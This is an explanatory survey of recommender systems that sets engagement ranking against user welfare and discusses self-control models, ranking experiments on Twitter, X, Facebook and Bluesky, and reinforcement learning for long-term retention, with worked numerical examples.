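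The platform also should not simply minimise unwanted viewing. At the best point in this example, the user watches 1.2 more items on average than she wants to, but she is still better off than she would be with duller content that she could easily leave.

A platform needs to find out whether longer use is leaving its users better or worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If reported satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and compulsive. They also suggest counting visitors. Longer sessions together with fewer visits are a warning sign, because impulse has less influence on the decision to open an app than on the decision to keep scrolling.

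### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta build on the idea that people's return visits reveal more than their behaviour within a session. They accept that impulse can also bring people back, but they assume that its effect fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile visit lasts much longer. The timing of visits might then distinguish returns driven by impulse from those that follow a worthwhile visit.

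Their model is a self-exciting point process, also called a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and the expected number of visits per unit of time at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁·e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂·e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where the sum runs over all earlier visits t′. The constant μ is the rate at which the user would open the app anyway. The number α₁ is how many further visits an earlier one triggers on average through impulse, and α₂ is the same for value. Both can differ from visit to visit, depending on what the user saw. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the two effects fade, and β₁ is the larger.

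Suppose a visit has α₁ = α₂ = 0.4, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, with time in days. Immediately afterwards, impulse raises the visit rate by 1.6 per day and value raises it by 0.4. A day later, impulse adds 0.03 and value adds 0.15. Early returns therefore mostly reflect impulse, while later ones mostly reflect value.

The model connects visits to content by describing each item with a known list of numbers and each user with two unknown lists, one for what tempts her and one for what she values. The closer a session's items match one of her lists, the larger the corresponding α. A fitting procedure searches for the lists and rates that make her actual visiting times most probable. The recommender can then rank items using only the list for what she values.

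Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure finds the right values. The proof assumes that the two effects fade at different speeds and that the user has seen sufficiently varied content. It also assumes that the content shown in a session does not depend on when the user visited before. Most recommenders violate this last assumption because they use the user's history to choose items.

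They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. In these simulations, ranking by the estimated second list gave users the highest utility possible. Ranking by the sum of both lists, which stood in for engagement, gave them little more than half as much once temptation and value conflicted even slightly. But when the two effects faded equally fast, the estimates of both lists were very poor.

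The test of decay rates also used about a million sessions for a single simulated user. Somebody who opened an app twenty times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike, which would help if such people also value the same things.

The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the method's main weakness is its assumption that the slow effect represents value, which more data would not fix. It would treat the visits of the woman who regretted her evenings with the drama serial as valuable. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning even when their long-term goals are unmet, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, on average, and cite evidence that retention and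 utility are correlated. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that their method improves the satisfaction of real users.

### Losses without an impulsive self

Maximising engagement can make users worse off even when they have perfect self-control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this happens when content takes longer to give people what they came for. For example, with p = 0 and W = 1, a visitor offered concise repair videos (v = 3, q = 0.5) watches 2 on average and gains 4. If the videos are padded (v = 1.3, q = 0.9), she watches 10 on average but gains only 3. Each decision to continue is sensible, because she still hasn't learnt how to make the repair.

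*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a different loss, from items the system never shows. In the paper's model, the recommender offers two items on each visit, and the user picks the one she prefers, or neither. Engagement measures only whether she picks something. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from random variation in each item's appeal. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and have negative value for everyone else. For example, if 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to a fan and −1 to anyone else, an average of 0.

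When the system offers two popular items, the user picks one of them on 84% of visits. If the system replaces one with a niche item, that figure drops to 76% for most people and rises to nearly 100% for a fan. The fan's engagement therefore rises by at most 16 percentage points, although the niche item is worth 99 times as much to her as a popular one. If fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never identifies the fans. Lengthening the horizon does not remove the problem, because for any discount factor below 1, never looking for fans still maximises engagement if their share is small enough.

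Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts by showing each user one item of each kind, popular and niche, and continues to show niche items only to users who keep choosing them. Most users skip the first niche item, and the system then returns to popular items. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy produces 0.12% less engagement and 53% more utility than the engagement-maximising policy. A completely myopic system that adopted it would lose 10.6% of its engagement and gain 29% in utility. The policy doesn't require measuring utility, because users' choices show who likes niche items.

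These percentages apply to the extreme case in which fans are vanishingly rare and their gains enormous. Almost all of the increase in average utility goes to a tiny minority, while most users get a slightly worse recommendation at the start. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether utilities can be added up across people, which the paper assumes without argument. In further simulations, where tastes were less extreme and the system did not know their distribution, trying out niche items still often raised utility while reducing engagement only slightly.

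### Whose preferences count

The table at the start of this section treats every unwanted item as a pure loss. The impulsive self gets something from these items, but the utility formula leaves it out. Kleinberg and colleagues make this choice openly, treating the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

That choice affects whether longer use leaves the user worse off. If the impulsive pleasure of an unwanted item counts as c, the second phase reduces the visit's value by p(W − c)/(1 − p) instead of pW/(1 − p). With p = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the visit in the table is worth 1.9 rather than 1.5, which is still less than the 2.5 without compulsion. But if c is greater than W, the extra items make the user better off, and the platform should keep showing them.

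One defence of leaving c out comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account Brown adopts. People have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want to be free of the craving, and if he gives in to it, he is estranged from himself. For Brown, a person's true self consists of the desires she endorses on reflection, even when she doesn't act on them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) offers another standard, a person's "considered preferences", which does not depend on a true self. These are the choices she would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

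Critics can object that this is paternalism. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may be doing exactly what she wants, and a designer who treats those hours as a failure of self-control substitutes his judgment for hers. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also grant that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, sometimes substantially, and that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences".

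Asking people what they want also has problems. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying and more socially appropriate. The higher satisfaction supports asking people, but the finding about social appropriateness fits the suspicion that they describe the reader they would like to be. The participants blamed the gap between the two kinds of preference on a mismatch between platforms' incentives and their own values.

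People may not always have a settled preference to discover. Psychologists have found, as Brown points out, that people construct some preferences only when asked. Behaviour can also reveal something a person has not yet recognised. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". A feed built only on what she said about herself might not have led her to consider whether she was. But users rarely know why they see a recommendation, and they may be wrong to treat it as evidence about themselves if, for example, the system was responding to their neighbourhood.

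These objections are reasons not to rely on reflection alone, but they don't make engagement ranking neutral. Treating every extra minute as a benefit is also a value judgment, because it ignores the user's wish to leave. The charge of paternalism is weaker when the user, rather than the designer, judges that she watched too much, as people do when they choose to set limits on their own phones. A question about a particular evening also leaves less room for wishful answers than a question about general tastes. People find it difficult to describe their preferences accurately, according to *Compass* (2026), and some researchers have used concrete examples of posts to help them.

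In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) want recommenders to learn what users think of their own preferences, including which ones they would be happy to have changed. A person who asks an app to get her interested in opera has consented to its influence, so banning all influence on preferences would not respect her autonomy.

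Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, observe that criticising companies for equating engagement with what users truly want is much easier than naming a good alternative. They can imagine a future in which users expect to choose the normative assumptions behind their feeds. The designer would still make part of that decision, because the same person may pick a strict feed at breakfast and switch it off at midnight, and the designer has to decide how easy the switch should be.

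## What experiments show about engagement ranking and its users

Researchers outside the companies cannot observe what a feed is worth to its users, but they can change the feed, or show people two versions of it, and ask them questions. Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, tests the ranking. Some experiments instead pay people to leave Facebook for a month, which tests the whole platform, including contact with friends, notifications and what people do with the time they get back. Any harm measured this way may have nothing to do with the order of the posts.

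Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary between posts or people. Suppose posts in one feed are 0.5 SD angrier on average than posts in another. If anger scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the first feed is angrier than a random post from the second about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For an effect of 0.1 SD, the figure is 53%.

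### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's engagement ranking with 806 users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order.

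| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
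| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranking made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the rise in happiness, but thought the other three emotions would fall. They reasoned that platforms test rankings for whether users come back, and that people come back to things that make them feel good.

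The engagement feed was angrier than the chronological feed, which consists entirely of tweets from followed accounts, so users' choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference. That choice could have explained the correlation earlier researchers found between angry posts and high engagement. For political tweets, participants also wanted the ranking's selection less than the chronological one (last row of the table), which is evidence against the possibility that people want the angriest tweets but have no button to ask for them.

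The ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed on tweets overall but worse on political tweets, so the gain must have come from non-political tweets. If a quarter of the tweets in both feeds were political, for example, the ranking's lead on non-political tweets would have to be about 0.14 SD. The ranking may therefore suit somebody who uses Twitter mainly for football or cookery better than a chronological feed.

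The audit measures the ranking at one point in time, so it does not show how months of such tweets affect a person. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people had discovered some of the accounts they followed through the ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' tone and political content instead, the results were qualitatively the same.

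Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes another audit, in which researchers asked X users about their values and tracked the posts they saw. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values. Epstein, quoted in the article, points to the heavy weight on replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions. That heavy weight is consistent with the weights Twitter published in 2023.

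### Feeds built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by participants' own answers. For each of roughly twenty tweets, a participant had said whether she wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

Suppose that a participant says yes to five of the ten tweets in her engagement feed, is indifferent to three and says no to two. In her chronological feed, the numbers are four, four and two. If yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and no as −1, the engagement feed averages 0.3 and the chronological feed 0.2. The simulated feed takes all nine tweets that she said yes to and one that left her indifferent, for an average of 0.9. It can never score below either of the others, because it picks the best ten tweets from both. Since the high score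 is guaranteed, the simulation is useful for showing what else changes.

The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by people on the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in the engagement feed, while attacks on the other side were about as common. Participants' feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A system that gave people what they asked for might thus make their feeds calmer and more one-sided.

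The extra exposure to the reader's own side may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. With only about twenty to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been no polite tweet from the other side to include. A real platform starts from thousands of candidates. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without the extra exposure, so a small change to the rule may be enough to avoid the side effect.

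*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* gives a more encouraging result on political variety, but from a much smaller study. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to react to eight posts in a mock feed, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage more with the reliable ones.

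Twenty interview participants then acted as feed designers. Each chose one of three fictional users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a news feed for that person from fifteen Facebook posts. These feeds overlapped with an engagement-ranked feed even less than random selections did. They were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked feed, so the narrowing in Milli and colleagues' simulation did not recur.

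But the fifteen posts were politically balanced by design, and people may choose more variety for a fictional user than for themselves. The researchers also interviewed only people whose behaviour and coins had conflicted, so the study cannot show how common such conflicts are. Participants preferred the feeds they had built to a list ranked by the posts' overall popularity, which was an easier test than comparison with a personalised feed would have been.

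### Switching the ranking off and on

An audit can show what a ranking selects, but measuring its effect on users requires giving them different feeds for weeks. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. This substantially changed the political content they saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Parallel experiments removed reshared posts, political advertisements or some of the content from like-minded sources, again with no detectable effect on political attitudes. Removing some like-minded content also did not change how much time users spent on Facebook.

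Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that these experiments only switched a ranking off. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X that tested switching the ranking on as well as off. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 people at the end. More than 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

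Among X users on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch also made their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. Among people already on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance, and did not change their political views. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

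Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. New users of the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Switching the ranking off later therefore does not restore the feed a person would have had without it. This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much control they like to have, and may react more strongly to the ranking.

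Both teams depended on the companies' own rankings, which outsiders cannot adjust. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises an experiment on Bluesky by Brady and colleagues, which *Nature* published in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 American users received one of three feeds at random. One ranked posts for engagement and another showed them chronologically. The third, "diversified extremity", demoted people who post extremely often and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

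Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Yet they did not post, like or share significantly more or less than users of the other feeds.

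After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The university's summary gives no figure for the difference, but this is one of the few results that compare how much users enjoyed using two rankings rather than how they rated single posts. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed to imitate commercial rankings, so the result may not apply to Facebook or X.

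### Hiding hostile posts and promoting better ones

Other researchers leave a company's ranking in place and alter its output with a browser extension. This tests the content of the feed while leaving the rest of the platform alone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. For six weeks in 2022, the extension hid posts and comments from half of the experiment's two groups if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. (A co-author's summary in ProMarket puts the threshold at two in ten.)

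The extension hid 7% of the content people would otherwise have seen. An index of engagement, which included time, reactions, posts and clicks on advertisements, fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

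Hiding toxic posts would have made these people worse off if more use meant more benefit. To test whether it does, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey and asked how much money they would want for reading similar ones in a later task. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was only suggestive evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. They wanted no more money to read a post that was full of swearing but not hateful than to read a milder version, and they found the one with swearing more entertaining. A person may therefore open the comments out of enjoyment or out of curiosity about something they would pay to avoid, and a toxicity classifier does not distinguish between the two.

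In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Others added news from reliable sources, or replaced political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would value or that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

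On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In an earlier experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed how often X users saw posts hostile to political opponents, which moved the gap by a similar amount, 2.1 degrees, after about ten days. The sample was 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*.

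With the changed ranking, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X's original ranking had already maximised time on the site, changing it could not have increased that time. A ranking trained on engagement can evidently fail to maximise engagement, as YouTube had found when demoting tabloid videos raised watch time.

Although the alternative rankings reduced polarisation, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and their wellbeing did not change. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. To explain it, Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. The ranking that moved outrage down reduced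 polarisation by 0.042 SD, nearly as much as adding news did, without significantly worsening users' experience. A replacement for engagement ranking can therefore benefit society without making individual users more satisfied.

The experiment changed only what people saw on a computer, although most social media use takes place on phones. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but the analysis includes only those who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The groups lost participants at similar rates, which makes the comparison fair, but the results may apply only to relatively committed volunteers.

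*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people with standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 SD, which challenges the assumption that people feel better when they see less hostility. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey.

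To check whether any disruption of the feed would have had the same effect, the researchers used the extension to hide an equal share of posts at random for another group, whose symptoms did not get worse. Among the possible causes, loneliness changed the most, rising by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people who saw many posts from friends and other ordinary users, and close to zero for heavy users of Reddit, which is organised by topic. Angry posts from friends may be unpleasant to read, but people who never see them may feel cut off because they don't know what their friends are angry about.

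This is one working paper with a fairly small sample, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing in a much larger sample. The interventions differ, though, because moving a friend's post down the feed is less drastic than removing it. The working paper also measures effects only on the people whose feeds were filtered, not on those whom toxic posts attack, and it does not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. Its finding is a reason not to assume that people would be better off without posts that make them angry.

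### Self-control and leaving the platform

The experiments so far don't show how much of their time on these apps people would rather have spent elsewhere. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They base this on a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' 2026 policy brief *Digital addiction*.

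In the first part of the experiment, the researchers temporarily paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and stayed lower after the payments ended. The lasting reduction is a sign of habit, because past payments would not affect people who decided afresh each day how much to use an app. In the second part, people could set limits on their own future screen time. These limits reduced use substantially, which suggests that people had been using their phones more than they meant to.

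The researchers estimated the 31% by fitting an economic model to the results and calculating how much less people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. A different model would give a different share. The experiment also indicated that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their lack of self-control. This is evidence against the two-selves model's assumption that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth.

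The estimate applies to the whole platform. Ranking may cause some of the unwanted time, but notifications, endless scrolling and boredom could too, and the experiment did not vary any of these separately.

Deactivation experiments, which pay people to switch off their accounts, also measure the effect of the platform as a whole. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' paper on mental health summarises the main results. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved people's subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to just above the 53rd percentile. A study published in 2025 found that leaving it before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. These gains are small on average, but they are evidence against the idea that people use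 Facebook because it makes them feel better.

A related study used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 and found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook was a very different product then, so the finding is about a social network coming to campus and has little to do with modern ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues' estimates give only limited support to the idea that ranking causes these losses. For people already on X's ranked feed, the estimates imply that moving to the chronological feed improved wellbeing by at most about 0.03 SD, less than deactivation did. The estimate for people who moved to the ranked feed is less precise, and a loss as large as 0.09 SD remains possible. The comparison with deactivation is rough because the platforms and questionnaires differ. But at least for established users, the order of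 the posts seems to explain only part of the gain from leaving.

### How the findings fit together

Companies have good evidence that engagement ranking increases use. In Twitter's randomised tests, cited by Milli and colleagues, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Meta's users became less active without engagement ranking, and new users of X's ranked feed were less likely to cut back. Platforms also run A/B tests to find the rankings that best retain users, so a ranking kept through years of such tests probably brings people back more than a simple alternative would. Twitter's tests of time spent are not direct evidence that people return more often, because they can stay longer on each visit instead.

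Higher retention is compatible with the dissatisfaction that Milli and colleagues found. Their participants slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall, which might be enough to bring people back more often even if the political tweets annoyed them. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because it shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows, including many that don't interest her. In the example of the twenty tweets, the engagement feed scored 0.3 and the chronological feed 0.2, but the user's own choices from the same tweets scored 0.9. A company that compared only the two feeds would correctly conclude that its ranking was better, but that ranking could still be far from what its users wanted.

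The findings on polarisation conflict less than they seem to because the researchers asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other side immediately after reading a tweet. In Meta's experiments, researchers asked about people's general attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change to their feeds. Irritation at a tweet can pass within the hour, and partisan feeling changes slowly. Stray and colleagues report that in the United States, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other party has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. Even if ranking caused all of that growth, it would add only 0.15 degrees in three months, a tenth of the effect they measured in their own experiment.

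That calculation does not explain why Stray's and Piccardi's teams found effects when Meta's did not. A likely reason is that a chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways, some of which may cancel out, while Stray's and Piccardi's teams selected posts specifically for their effect on hostility. Their results show that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that engagement ranking made people more hostile in the first place.

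All of these experiments are also limited because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else continues to post for the old ranking. If publishers write angrier headlines because the ranking rewards them, those headlines appear in the chronological feeds too, so comparing the feeds does not reveal the harm. Similarly, a user who leaves Facebook for a month while their friends stay loses touch with them. If everyone left, they could meet elsewhere, and leaving might be worth more to each of them. Bursztyn and colleagues, whose work the paper on toxicity and mental health cites, argue that such network effects can trap users on a platform. If so, a high rate of return partly reflects how many of a user's friends also return.

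## Reinforcement learning over many visits

Engineers who want a recommender to optimize for long-term results usually target retention, because companies can log whether people return. Reinforcement learning can pursue this target by giving up some immediate reward for more later, but engineers still choose what counts as reward.

### Recommendation as a decision process

RL researchers describe the problem as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what happens next. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, define the parts of the process for FeedRec, a recommender for endless product feeds developed at the Chinese online retailer JD.com:

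- The state s is the user's profile plus every item shown so far, with the user's response and the time spent on it.
- The action a is the next item. In feeds that display several items at once, the action is a whole list.
- The transition adds the new item and the response to the state. It is uncertain because the system can't know in advance how the user will respond.
- The reward r is a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling and a bonus for returning, β/v, where v is the time between two visits and β is a constant.
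- The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Zou and colleagues reason that people return sooner when they are satisfied. But the largest bonuses come from people who check the app compulsively. If β is 24 and v is in hours, someone who returns after an hour earns the system a bonus of 24, compared with 1 for someone who returns after a day.

To compare actions, the system needs to know how much reward will follow from each state. The value function of a policy π, written V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a user who starts in state s. A related function, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the system shows item a now and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation connects the two by splitting the total into the immediate reward and the value of the next state, s′:

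Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·V(s′)]

With this equation, a system that has good estimates of V can choose well over months by looking only one step ahead. But the state includes the user's habits and tastes, so a policy can also increase its reward by changing what she wants.

### When the chance of return depends on the content

Suppose a video app fills every visit with one kind of content and gets a reward of 1 whenever the user watches a recommended video to the end. Clickbait earns 0.6 per visit on average, and after each visit there is an 80% chance that the user comes back. With no further discounting, the value of a user who has just opened the app is the reward from this visit plus an 80% chance of being in the same position again, so V = 0.6 + 0.8·V. In general, for a reward r and a chance of return p,

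V = r / (1 − p)

| Content | Reward per visit | Chance of return | Expected number of visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.6 | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| Solid | 0.5 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Compulsive | 0.6 | 95% | 20 | 12 |

A bandit would rank clickbait above solid content because clickbait gets more reward per visit. Counting later visits corrects this mistake, but it also puts compulsive content far ahead of both. The lead of compulsive over solid content grows from 0.1 on a single visit to 7 over all visits. Compulsive content's total of 12 would be the same whether every user was delighted to return or most of them wished they had deleted the app. If users regret the compulsive content, the bandit was also wrong to rank it above solid content, and counting later visits makes that error worse.

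A reward that measured satisfaction would help, but only if it could be negative. Suppose users are glad of 40% of their visits for solid content and 25% of their visits for compulsive content. If the reward is 1 for a visit they are glad of and 0 otherwise, solid content is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 and compulsive content 0.25/0.05 = 5. Compulsive content still scores higher because its fifteen other visits add 0 to the total instead of lowering it. If a regretted visit counts as −1, and users regret 10% of the solid visits and 50% of the compulsive ones, solid content is worth 3 and compulsive content −5.

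The correction for clickbait also depends on the discount factor. If the system applies a discount factor γ on top of the chance of return p, the value becomes r/(1 − γp), and solid content overtakes clickbait only when γ is above about 0.71. The chance of return must also depend on the content. In the theoretical model behind Spotify's podcast recommender, Maystre and colleagues assume that every user has the same fixed chance of leaving each day, whatever the app recommends. That chance acts only as a discount factor, so the model would never penalise a recommendation for driving a user away. In this model, the benefit of looking ahead comes instead from habits listeners form with particular shows.

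### Learning values from pairs of visits

Companies don't know the true return rates, so they have to estimate values from their logs. Meta did this for its advertising, as Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They used SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.

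1. The system takes two consecutive interactions by one user from the log. It records the first state and ad, the reward, the next state and ad, and the number of days τ between them.
2. It computes a target, r + γ^τ · Q(s′, a′), using its current estimate of Q for the second interaction. If the user did not return within about two weeks, the target is just r.
3. It adjusts a neural network so that its estimate of Q(s, a) moves closer to the target.
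4. It repeats this for further pairs. A separate copy of the network, updated every 100 training steps, supplies the targets, so that they don't shift with every adjustment.

In the clickbait example, if all estimates start at 0, every target in the first pass is 0.6. In the second pass, the targets are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the users who returned and 0.6 for the rest, an average of 1.08. The average rises to 1.46 in the third pass and 2.68 in the tenth. The estimates approach the true value of 3 without the system having to follow any user through all of their visits.

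SARSA estimates the value of the policy that produced the log, but those estimates are enough to improve that policy. Suppose an app always shows clickbait, so that a user is worth 3. Showing her solid content once and clickbait afterwards is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, so the app should switch to solid content. If compulsive content is available, it scores 0.6 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.45, so the app would choose it by the same calculation.

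Xu and colleagues call this one-step policy improvement. Meta's existing system scored each ad by the advertiser's bid times the estimated probability of a conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription. They changed the score to

(1 − α) · (existing score) + α · Q(s, a)

and proved that, if the Q-values are exact, the new policy produces at least as many discounted conversions as the old one. They set α to 0.96, which sounds drastic, but the existing scores were hundreds of times larger than the Q-values. The new term made up at most 8% of the total, because Meta did not want to depart far from a system that earns most of its money.

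In a six-week A/B test with about 40 million users in each group, the new score raised weekly conversions by 4% to 10%, while the number of ads shown stayed almost the same. The paper describes this as an improvement in long-term user engagement, but the test measured purchases and other actions that advertisers want, not session length, return visits or satisfaction. The horizon was also short. With a discount factor of about 0.8 per day, a conversion a week later had about a fifth of its full weight.

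Q-learning, which FeedRec uses, estimates values under the best possible policy instead of the existing one. In step 2 it replaces Q(s′, a′), the value of the ad the user actually saw next, with the highest Q-value of any item the system could have shown. However, the log may contain few or no responses to that item, and its value may be the highest only because the network has overestimated it. The error then enters the next target and spreads to earlier states. The values can become unstable or grow without limit when training combines three things: old data, a neural network, and targets that are themselves estimates. Zou and colleagues call this danger the "deadly triad".

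Recommending lists creates another problem, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten items from a thousand candidates, too many for a system to learn a separate value for each. SlateQ, which Google researchers tested in live experiments on YouTube in 2019, assumes that a list's value is the sum of contributions from its items, so the system has to learn only the values of single items. Maystre and colleagues explain that SlateQ was designed to increase the total time a user spent before a viewing session ended, so it did not account for effects on later sessions.

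### Spotify's sixty days

Estimating a value over months is much harder, because one recommendation hardly changes what a person does over that time. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 200 users per group to tell a return rate of 80% from one of 90%, but about 1.4 million per group to tell 90% from 90.1%. Maystre and colleagues had data on 2.56 million recommendations from each of two policies. They could not tell the policies apart by comparing the total time users spent on podcasts in the next 60 days, even though A/B tests had shown that one policy was much better in the long run.

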